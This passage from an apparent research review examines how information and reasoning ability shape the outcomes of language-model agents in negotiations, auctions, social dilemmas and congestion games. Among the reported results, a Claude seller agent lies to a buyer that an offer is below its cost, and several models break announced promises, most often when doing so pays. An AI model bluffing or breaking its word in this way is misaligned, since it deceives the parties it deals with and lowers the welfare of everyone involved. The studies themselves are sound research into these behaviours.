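| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 | −8.8 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 | −6.9 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 | +10.1 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 | +13.5 |

In the auctions, full information lowered total gains for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. With every model, sellers set their asks further above their costs, and with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, buyers bid further below their values. Suppose an item costs a seller 40 and is worth 80 to a buyer, and both know this. Any price from 40 to 80 is an equilibrium if both name it, but they have no way to agree on one. If the seller asks for 70 and the buyer bids 50, the trade fails and they lose the entire gain of 40. A wider gap between value and cost leaves more room for such mismatches. In the markets with the widest gaps, nine models completed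 fewer trades under full information, while in those with the narrowest gaps, several completed more.

Each side still has some reason to want the information. In a test of four models by Erdogan and colleagues, the sellers' share of the gains fell when only the buyers had exact figures and rose when only the sellers had them. When both sides had them, total gains fell for the GPT models and Grok but rose for Gemini.

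Agents could lower total welfare even when they reach a deal. Suppose agent A has two units of X and one of Y, while agent B has one of X and two of Y. A values each unit of X at 20 and each unit of Y at 80, while B values each unit of X at 80 and each unit of Y at 20.

| Exchange | A gains | B gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 2 X for 2 Y | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| A gives 1 X for 2 Y | 140 | 40 | 180 |

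If B proposes the even exchange and A replies with the uneven one, A has made an *extractive counteroffer*, which raises the gain of the agent making it but lowers the other side's gain and the total. If B accepts, Q is 1, W is 0.75 and the realisation gap is 0.25. An agent that knows only B's ranking can't tell whether B would accept. For example, if B valued X at 55 and Y at 45, the uneven exchange would leave B 35 worse off than no trade. In an example from Erdogan and colleagues, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents reached the maximum total under coarse information but only 75% of it under full information, when A got two units of Y for one of X.

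GPT-6 Sol shows the same effect on average. In the 30 markets where B had more opportunity to extract, extractive counteroffers per negotiation rose from 0.63 under coarse information to 1.50 under full information. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5. In the terms used earlier for replacing an agent, B captured 22.5 points of value and the pair destroyed 11.4.

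Total gains can rise even when an agent makes more extractive counteroffers. GPT-6 Luna's rose under full information, although it made more of these counteroffers in every group of markets. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 also achieved higher total gains with full information, and both sides gained in every group. With coarse information, Sonnet and Luna had captured only about 70% of the possible gains, while GPT-6 Sol was already close to the maximum, so Sonnet and Luna had far more to gain from finding better trades.

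### More agreement on less equal terms

In bargaining over a single item, every agreed price creates the same total, so only a failure to agree lowers the sum of payoffs. Full information often made agreement more likely. With up to six messages, Grok 4.7 agreed in 80% of negotiations under coarse information and in all of them under full information. But the average Nash score of those agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, and a score of 0.17 corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4. Full information therefore raised social welfare here but made the division much less equal. Grok had also proposed better-balanced prices during these negotiations, since its candidate quality rose from 0.79 to 0.97.

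Whoever sent the first message had a large advantage. With two messages, one side names a price and the other accepts or refuses. Under full information, GPT-5.1 as a seller took 97.3% of the surplus when it moved first and 0.4% when it moved second. Longer conversations made the split more even for several models. Under full information, when the limit rose from two messages to six, the average score for agreements between copies of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.24 to 0.92, and GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.06 to 0.83.

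Equilibrium play would not produce this improvement. The final message can only accept or reject, so in a six-message negotiation the side that starts also makes the last offer. A starter who knows the other side's figure can wait until then and offer almost nothing, and a purely self-interested partner will accept. Grok 4.7 came closest to this, with sellers taking 98.7% of the surplus when they started and 17.4% when they did not. GPT-5.1 also moved toward this strategy. Under full information, it held out until its last possible offer in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those it demanded more than it had before. With coarse information, it held out that long in only 5 negotiations and raised its demand in 2 of them. The models that divided the surplus evenly were either less skilled at this game or more inclined to be fair, and we cannot tell which from their prices alone.

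### When detail and conversation help

Knowing exact values helped more when there were more resources to trade. Erdogan and colleagues tested a version with ten resources, where the simple rule of handing over everything the other side had less of achieved only 43% to 72% of the maximum. Full information improved the best proposals of all ten models and the final results of nine, while GPT-6 Sol's result hardly changed. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the possible gains. Agents had more to discover in these markets, and this outweighed any greater incentive to extract. The evidence comes from only six underlying markets, each run twice with the resource names swapped.

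Conversation can replace some disclosure. Raising the message limit in trade negotiations from two to twelve improved GPT-5.1's results by 30.6 percentage points when it started with the least information, but by only 2.8 when it started with full information. Agents can also use conversation to mislead. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer, which valued the item at 26.6, raised its offer to 26, and the seller refused. The pair lost a surplus of 4.2 to the bluff, much as traders lose surplus to strategic pricing in the double auction.

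Full information also prevented some simple errors. Sonnet tried to accept loss-making prices in 8 of 90 bargaining negotiations under the least information and 5 of 90 under coarse information, but never under full information. In 11 of those 13 cases, Sonnet had written in its reasoning that it should reject the price.

It also matters who gets the information. In a separate test with four models, a third copy of the model acted as a mediator with instructions to maximise total gains, and each side could accept or reject its proposal. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum, whereas agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with full information. When the mediator had coarse information or less, direct negotiation did better than mediation. The mediator and the negotiators had different goals as well as different information,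 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping exact values from the two sides.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, suggest that the effect of information depends on whether individual and collective interests align. They had ten copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games for 20 rounds and varied how many of the others' past actions each copy could see. More information tended to help or make no difference in three games where individually appealing behavior also suited the group. It tended to lower welfare in three games with free-riding or congestion, and in one of these the group did best when the copies saw none of the others' past actions. Ilami and Heydari attribute the effect mainly to imitation, whereas Erdogan's traders could do harm by using exact values to demand more.

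### What these results can show about skill

Erdogan and colleagues varied the agents' information but not their skill, so their results do not directly show whether more skilled agents raise or lower welfare. An agent with full information may do more damage because it can now use a skill it already had. It may also do more damage because it misjudges what the other side will accept, as when a seller in an auction plays badly by asking for too much and losing the sale.

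In two-resource trade, full information lowered total gains for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 but raised them for GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. The models whose gains fell are probably the stronger ones in each family. Opus ranks above Sonnet in Anthropic's range, Grok 4.7 is the later release, and Sol did far better than Luna with coarse information. This is only weak evidence that skill is linked to the loss, because there are just three pairs of models and a model that already achieves nearly all the possible gains has little room to improve. The experiment also did not measure strategic skill independently, and it used low reasoning effort throughout, so it cannot show whether more reasoning would have prevented the failed trades.

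Full information also lowered auction performance when different models traded with each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3, and found drops of 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Performance fell even in the pairings with Gemini, which had gained from full information when it traded with itself. To measure the effect of skill, researchers would have to replace one agent and then both with stronger versions, as Liang and Xu did in their supply chain, and repeat the comparison at each level of disclosure.

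## Reasoning ability and cooperation in social dilemmas

Traders can lose value by demanding too much of each other, but players in a social dilemma can lose it without any disagreement, because the choice that is best for each of them harms the others. An agent that reasons better should find that choice more reliably, so we might expect better reasoning to lower welfare. Whether it does depends heavily on how often the players meet and whether they know when they will stop meeting.

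### The argument that reasoning leads to defection

Many experiments use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Recent models nearly always act on this. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models, and all except GPT-4o defected almost every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as the models in CoopEval had done. But the dominance argument depends on the players choosing independently, which is doubtful when the other player is a copy. Some models switched to full cooperation when told in the prompt that the two players were similar enough, at somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. Higher reasoning effort brought the models closer to the study's formal theory of similarity,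 so more reasoning does not necessarily favour defection, even in a one-shot game.

Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, because defecting in one round can lose them cooperation in later rounds. This reason disappears if both know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so both defect in it. Their choices in round nine therefore cannot affect round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called *backward induction*, leaves each player with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned if both had always cooperated.

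The conclusion holds only if each player expects the other to reason the same way at every step. Against a partner who plays *tit-for-tat* (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move), constant defection earns 14 over ten rounds, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32. A player who recognises such a partner should therefore cooperate for almost the whole series.

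Limited players can also sustain cooperation, as the game theorist Abraham Neyman proved in 1985. He modelled each player as a simple machine with a limited number of internal states. A machine needs only two states to play *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. It needs ten states to cooperate nine times with a steady cooperator and then defect, because it has to count the rounds. A machine with nine states can delay its first defection only until round nine. It then earns 5 and 1 points in the last two rounds, the same total of 6 it would have earned by cooperating. If both players are limited to nine states and play grim trigger, neither can gain by switching, and each earns 30 points. Neyman also proved that much larger machines can come close to full cooperation in a long enough series, provided their number of states stays within a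 fixed power of the number of rounds.

If we give one of the two machines a tenth state, it can count the rounds and defect in the last one. This raises its own total to 32 and lowers its partner's to 27, so the pair loses 1 point overall. If both machines can count, neither can rely on the other to cooperate in the last round, and cooperation can start to unravel in earlier rounds. A language model given the round number in its prompt can already track the rounds, although it may still fail to complete the backward induction.

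### When nobody knows which round is the last

Backward induction needs a known last round to start from. Suppose instead that after every round the game continues with probability δ. Two grim-trigger players who cooperate can each expect 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects at once gets 5, and then 1 in every later round. Cooperation is a best response if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2

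| Continuation probability | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Below one half, even the harshest punishment available, permanent mutual defection, cannot sustain cooperation in every round. Above one half, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but constant defection remains one too. The repeated game then resembles the stag hunt, where players who predict each other perfectly may settle on either outcome. Better reasoning can show a player that cooperation would be beneficial, but it cannot show that the partner has also realized this.

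### People and early learning agents

In people, intelligence appears to help cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) split participants into groups with higher and lower reasoning scores and had them play repeated games within their own group. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more with experience. Intelligence mattered most when players had to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss, which is the calculation in the table above. Because the researchers grouped people by ability, they did not observe how one able player affects a less able group.

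In the first well-known result from machine learning, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained neural networks to play two video games and found that larger networks were more aggressive in one and more cooperative in the other. In the first game, Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the rival from play. In the second, Wolfpack, two wolves chased a prey and earned more if both were close when they caught it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) credits this work with extending social dilemmas to settings where cooperation is a whole way of playing instead of a single move.

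Leibo and colleagues suggested that the larger networks were better at learning whichever behavior was harder. In Gathering, attacking a rival required learning to aim at a moving target, while collecting apples peacefully did not. In Wolfpack, the harder behavior was hunting together. The result concerns learning capacity in small networks and predates current language models by nearly a decade, but it does explain why greater capability might increase cooperation in one social dilemma and reduce it in another.

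### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reported that language models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than ordinary ones. They used a *public goods game*, in which players choose how much to pay into a common pool that grows and is then shared equally. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, and the pool paid out 1.6 times what the agents put in:

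payoff = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × total contributions / 7

Each token contributed to the pool produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.23 to its contributor. If all seven players contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If one keeps his 20 tokens while the others contribute everything, he ends with 47.4 and they each end with 27.4. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20.

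Each round, agents also chose between two groups with separate pools, and members of one group could reward or punish each other. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost the giver 1 and took 3 from the recipient. Every agent had another 20 tokens for this stage, so each would earn 52 per round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode. We can use these two figures to normalise welfare. Since rewards only transfer tokens and each punishment destroys 4, we can also estimate how much the agents lost to punishment.

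| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff | Normalised welfare | Estimated loss to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.57 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0.12 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | −0.25 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.12 | 5.2 |
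| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.31 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | −0.01 | 3.4 |

The four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. The clearest free-rider was o1-mini, which contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions and eventually stopped contributing. But the two kinds of model differed in more than reasoning, including their developers and the rest of their training. Only o3-mini was tested at several levels of effort, and its contributions rose with effort while its payoffs fell. Agents punished more as effort rose, but free-riding followed no steady pattern. They contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 7% of decisions at low effort, in none at medium effort and in 30% at high effort. (The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, and the rest from five.)

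In a single round of the group without sanctions, an agent concerned only with its own payoff did best by free-riding. Free-riding was riskier where agents could punish each other. Withholding all 20 tokens saves an agent 15.4, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it. The prompts deliberately gave no goal, and in its written reasons o1-mini took its goal to be maximising its own payoff. Its low contributions therefore reflect its interpretation of the task as well as its reasoning ability. Llama 3.3 contributed partly because it expected the project to earn more. This was true for the group, but each token it contributed lowered its own payoff by 0.77.

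Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found broadly the same behavior from Llama and o1-mini when they changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story. All of these models have since been superseded, and newer results don't show a general trend toward free-riding. Human contributions usually fall over the rounds of a public goods game. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of eleven language models showed this decline, while contributions ended where they had started for three models and higher for seven.

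*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison between reasoning-oriented models and related models. On behavior in a public goods game, GPT-5 pro scored 91 and GPT-5.1 scored 93. Gemini 3's Deep Think version scored 87 and Gemini 3 Pro 88, while a reasoning-oriented DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89 and the ordinary version 87. The reasoning versions scored 6 to 11 points lower on communication in this game. The behavior scores combine several measures, such as payoffs and cooperation, so they do not show whether reasoning raised or lowered contributions. They show little sign, however, of a gap as large as the one between Llama and o1-mini.

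### Prisoner's dilemmas with short and long futures

In a public goods game, it is hard to retaliate against one free-rider, especially when players' labels change every round, as they did in this experiment. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only two players, so a player always knows who defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments of this game with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had a stated probability of ending after each round and lasted at most 30 rounds. In the main tournaments, the models played alongside ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play. After every phase, strategies that had scored well gained places in a population of 24, and those that had scored poorly lost them.

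The table gives each model's rate of cooperation. The older pair was Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer pair was Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Continuation probability | Older Gemini | Newer Gemini | Older GPT | Newer GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63.1% | 85.2% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.3% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | not tested | 2.2% | not tested | 95.7% |

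When matches were likely to last long enough for grim trigger to work, both newer models cooperated more than their predecessors and scored more per move. When the continuation probability fell to 0.25, well below the threshold of one half, Gemini almost stopped cooperating. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and had died out by the third phase. Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting then took over the whole population. These players defect against each other from the start, so they would have earned about 1 point per move instead of the 3 available from cooperation.

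Gemini's defection in the short games was a good response to the incentives but lowered welfare. In the long games, its defection was sometimes a mistake. At a continuation probability of 0.9, a player who always cooperates against grim trigger should earn about 29 points per match, given the 30-round limit. The newer Gemini cooperated against grim trigger only 70% of the time and averaged 21.9 points, no better than the older Gemini's 24.6. Greater skill here would have raised both players' payoffs.

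The tournaments varied the models and the horizon but gave every model the same prompt, which included an instruction to maximise total score. Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore controlled the agents' stated goal better than the public goods experiment did. However, they ran each main tournament only once, and the newer models differed from the older ones in many ways. The reproduction rule also squared each strategy's relative score, so a strategy with a small lead could quickly dominate the population.

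A game with a known number of rounds tests backward induction more directly. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) behaved in the last round much as they had in earlier rounds. Among the newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2), some kept cooperating to the end and others systematically defected in the last round.

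A selfish player's best reply is to defect in the last round, but this lowers the players' joint payoff much less than full backward induction does. With the payoffs used above, two players who cooperate for 19 rounds and both defect in the twentieth earn 116 points together, compared with 120 for full cooperation and 40 for constant defection. The partners here followed fixed strategies, so a player who cooperated until late in the game was not necessarily failing to reason backwards.

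When the payoffs changed to make cooperation the dominant strategy, the newer models cooperated almost all the time, while the older models did so less consistently. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. The comparison suggests that the newer models' choices follow the payoffs more closely, which can increase or decrease cooperation.

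### What further training changes

Comparing versions of the same model gives better control over those differences. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied seven families of small open models at three stages of training. The *base* model has learned only to continue text, the fine-tuned model has also been trained on example answers, and what the study calls the aligned model has been trained further on preferences or rewards. At each stage, copies of the model played social dilemmas with one another for 200 rounds and could see up to either 2 or 40 past rounds.

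In the donation game, each of three players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit both of the others. The table shows how often models cooperated when they could see 40 rounds. In both games, every act of cooperation adds the same amount to the total payoff, so the cooperation rate equals normalised welfare, with universal defection as the baseline.

| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
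|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 0.8 returned to the contributor per unit | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Public goods, 0.4 returned per unit | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |
| Donation, total benefit 2.4 times the cost | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Donation, total benefit 1.1 times the cost | 54.3% | 13.4% | 8.7% |

The base models cooperated slightly more than half the time and hardly responded to the payoffs, much like the coin-flippers who did well in a prisoner's dilemma by accident. Further training made the models more sensitive to the cost of cooperating in the public goods game and lowered welfare. Averaged over six games, showing models a record of 40 rounds instead of 2 reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 for fine-tuned models and 11 for aligned models.

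This decline was avoidable. The prompts put the chance of another round at 99% and told the models to consider long-run payoffs. In the donation game, grim trigger can sustain giving if the continuation probability is at least the cost divided by the total benefit. That ratio is 0.42 in the easier version and 0.91 in the harder one, so mutual giving was an equilibrium in both. A model surrounded by defectors may still have been right to defect, since the group had settled near the worse of two equilibria and no model could gain by switching to giving on its own.

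Liu and colleagues varied how the models were trained rather than their strategic skill, and most of the change in behavior had already appeared after fine-tuning on examples. Their largest models have about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the pattern may not hold for those systems. It is still evidence against the idea that training a model to be helpful will make it cooperate with copies of itself.

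### Groups of hundreds

Two players can punish each other's defections precisely, which can make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish player. In the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 a round against its cooperative strategies, while the cooperative strategies earned 3.00 against one another. An owner who expected cooperative opponents would therefore have chosen a cooperative agent.

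Large groups remove much of this protection. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three 20-round games. In separate prompts, they requested strategies that served the group and selfish ones. The models then turned their strategies into 9,216 programs, which could play in groups of up to 256. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a defector.

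In one of the games, players harvest a shared resource such as a forest. When the stock is full, each can take 2 units or 4. If everyone takes 2, half the stock remains, and it grows back to full before the next round. Players who do this for 19 rounds and take 4 in the last earn 42 each. If everyone takes 4 in the first round, nothing grows back, and they earn only 4 each in the whole game. In a group of 64, however, when one player takes 2 extra units, the other 63 bear nearly all of the later loss.

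Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users to see which strategies would spread. Users tended to copy the model and prompt type of others with higher payoffs. The table shows the welfare the population eventually reached, on a scale from the lowest possible total to the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

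In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish prompts. Some small groups consisted entirely of agents with group-minded prompts, and these groups did so well that other users copied their prompts. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of such agents by chance.

Group size also changed the incentives in the public goods game. The pool always doubled contributions, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that the threat of failure can turn such a game into a coordination problem. A player gains by contributing only when the group would otherwise fall exactly one contributor short, which is unlikely among 64 players.

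Most of the selfish defection was therefore close to a best reply. However, the experiment varied the prompt and the model, and did not compare more and less skilled versions of one agent. A lack of skill also lowered welfare when agents instructed to serve the group failed to work out how. Groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only about 50% of the possible welfare from the shared resource. In the collective-risk game, groups with too many group-minded strategies contributed more than was useful.

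### Broken promises

When a group is too large for its members to retaliate against individuals, people often try to agree in advance. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would do what they had announced when there was no penalty for breaking their word. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played six one-shot games for three to five players. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68.2% for Gemini.

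The rates varied with who would gain, assuming that everyone else kept their promises.

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| The agent gains and the group does not lose | 72.9% |
| The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The agent does not gain and the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither the agent nor the group gains | 19.3% |

In the three-player public goods game, for example, the pool pays out 1.5 times what it receives. An agent that promised 5 tokens and contributes nothing gains 2.5, while each of the others loses 2.5, so the total falls by 2.5. Keeping the tokens is the dominant strategy, so agents following their instructions to maximise their own payout would break the promise. Models nevertheless took such harmful opportunities much less often than harmless ones, even though both raised their own payouts, so those payouts do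 not fully explain their choices.

Breaking a promise can seem harmless to each agent but cause harm when several agents reason the same way. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who volunteers for a task gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, all players lose 5. When two of three players have promised to volunteer, either can drop out and gain 1 without harming anyone if the other still volunteers, which raises the total from 1 to 2. If both drop out, the total is −15. For illustration, if each broke the promise with the average probability of 72.9%, the expected total would be about −7. The study tested one model at a time against fixed announcements, so it did not measure this collective loss.

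A more skilled agent would expect the other volunteer to think of dropping out too. It might then keep its promise, because dropping out risks a loss of 5 for a gain of 1. With the payoffs above, volunteering is the better choice whenever the chance that the other drops out exceeds one in six. Looking one step further ahead could therefore raise welfare here, although two equally far-sighted players might both volunteer and waste one of their efforts.

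Shi and colleagues assigned the promises to the models, which may have taken them less seriously than promises of their own. When models broke a promise, their written reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of doing so, and many traces did not mention the announcement at all. A model that never considered its promise was playing the one-shot game as if no one had made an announcement, rather than choosing betrayal as a strategy.

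## Crowding, collusion and wasteful contests

In a social dilemma, defection harms the players themselves. A strategic gain can also harm people outside the bargain, such as the customers of two sellers who stop competing. The harm can spread through a shared road or network, and rivals can use up much of a prize's value in fighting over it.

### When drivers learn of a better road

In Pigou's example, every driver knew both roads. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, ask what happens when some drivers don't know a road and a navigation app then shows it to them. An *informational Braess paradox* occurs if the drivers who receive the new information end up with longer journeys. (The name comes from Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that a new road can slow everyone down.)

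Suppose 4,250 people drive between two towns. They can take a direct road or go through a village, with two roads into it and two roads out. The delays below are adapted from an example by Acemoglu and colleagues and converted into minutes. In each, x is the number of drivers on that road, in thousands.

| Road | Minutes | Who knows it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 10x | Everyone |
| Valley road to the village | 5x | Group B (1,000 drivers) |
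| Hill road to the village | 7.5 + 10x | Group A (3,250 drivers) |
| Bridge road from the village | 13.3x | Group A |
| Ring road from the village | 20 | Group B |

In equilibrium, everyone in group B drives through the village on the valley and ring roads (5 + 20 minutes). In group A, 750 drivers take the hill and bridge roads (15 + 10 minutes) and 2,500 take the direct road. Every journey takes 25 minutes.

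If one driver in group A discovers the valley road, she can combine it with the bridge road and arrive in 15 minutes instead of 25. But if the whole group discovers it, 1,500 of them use that route. The valley road fills up, so group B moves to the direct road, which fills up too. In the new equilibrium, all 4,250 drivers take 27.5 minutes, which is 2.5 minutes longer than before the discovery.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every route includes a road that no other route uses, or if the network consists of several such networks joined end to end. In any other network, some combination of delays and prior knowledge produces the paradox. They expect few real road networks to be immune, but the theorem shows only that the paradox is possible, not how common it is. They also prove that differences in drivers' knowledge do not raise the worst-case price of anarchy, so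 it stays at 4/3 for delays like those in the table. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) shows that under another simple definition of performance, no network gets worse.

### Seven small models and one shared resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested crowding with language models small enough to run on a phone or in a car. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. If demand stayed within capacity, those who used the resource scored +1 and those who held back scored −1. If demand exceeded capacity, the system overloaded and the scores reversed.

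The agents used old models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model saw a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one. A separate program turned the prediction into p, the probability that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, and its probability of using the resource was

d · p + (1 − d) · (1 − p)

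An agent with a disposition of 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with a disposition of 0 does the opposite. If the forecast is an 80% chance of free space, the first agent tries to use the resource 80% of the time and the second tries 20% of the time.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | How the agents behave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | Use the resource at random, at a rate equal to capacity divided by seven |
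| 2 | Identical | Adjust their dispositions after wins and losses |
| 3 | Different | Follow their own forecasts |
| 4 | Different | Adjust their dispositions after wins and losses |
| 5 | Different | Also form groups with agents of similar disposition |

When there was room for fewer than half of the seven agents, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. With room for four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload fell almost to zero when capacity was abundant. Johnson found the same crossover, near half the population, with 11 and 15 agents. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. This limited how many moved together, and with room for two it cut overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4. With abundant capacity, the grouping generally made overload worse.

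Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps. For example, a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run the same cheap software in every car. But the level 1 agents had an advantage unrelated to their simplicity. Johnson built into them the access rate that makes average demand equal capacity. The other agents never saw the capacity, although the program used it to process their forecasts.

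We can estimate how much this matters by comparing level 1 with seven agents who know nothing and flip fair coins.

| Capacity | Overload at level 1's access rate | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse when capacity is below half the population and better when it is above half, just as the sophisticated agents did. This resemblance may arise because the seven starting dispositions in levels 4 and 5 are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so followers and anti-followers offset each other. If all the models made the same forecast, average demand would start at 3.5 whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stayed around 3 or 4 even when capacity was higher. Much of the crossover could therefore come from agents whose demand does not adapt to capacity,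 and the experiment does not isolate the effect of intelligence.

In the scarcest setting, with room for one, followers at level 5 won 84.2% of the time, although the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Most of these wins must have come from holding back while others caused an overload, rather than from getting the resource. Demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so holding back accounts for at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points.

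The scoring also conflicts with the aim of avoiding overload. If the resource has room for one agent and exactly one uses it, that agent wins and the other six lose, for a total of −5. If two agents try, the system overloads but the total is +3. Overload lowers welfare here only if it causes damage that the scores leave out. In Johnson's example of hospital devices sharing a wireless channel, that damage could be a delayed alert to a nurse.

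### Larger models in the same game

To check that the failures did not come from using small models, Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), which appeared a month earlier. That study tested commercial models in groups of three or four and told them the number of agents and the capacity. With four agents and room for two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. If each agent sought access at random half the time, which would match average demand to capacity, overload would occur in 31.25% of rounds.

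Mori and Johnson warn that the comparison is not well controlled, because the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added. Personality had a larger effect than size. When three large models shared a system with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%.

The 72.5% is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the study. At least three of the four agents must have used the resource in an overloaded round, so the average agent would have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models into a category whose members did so in only 20.6% of rounds on average. We should therefore not treat the study as firm evidence that larger models crowd more.

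Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models cause overload because they reason alike. For N agents who each use a resource with probability p, the variance of demand is

N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

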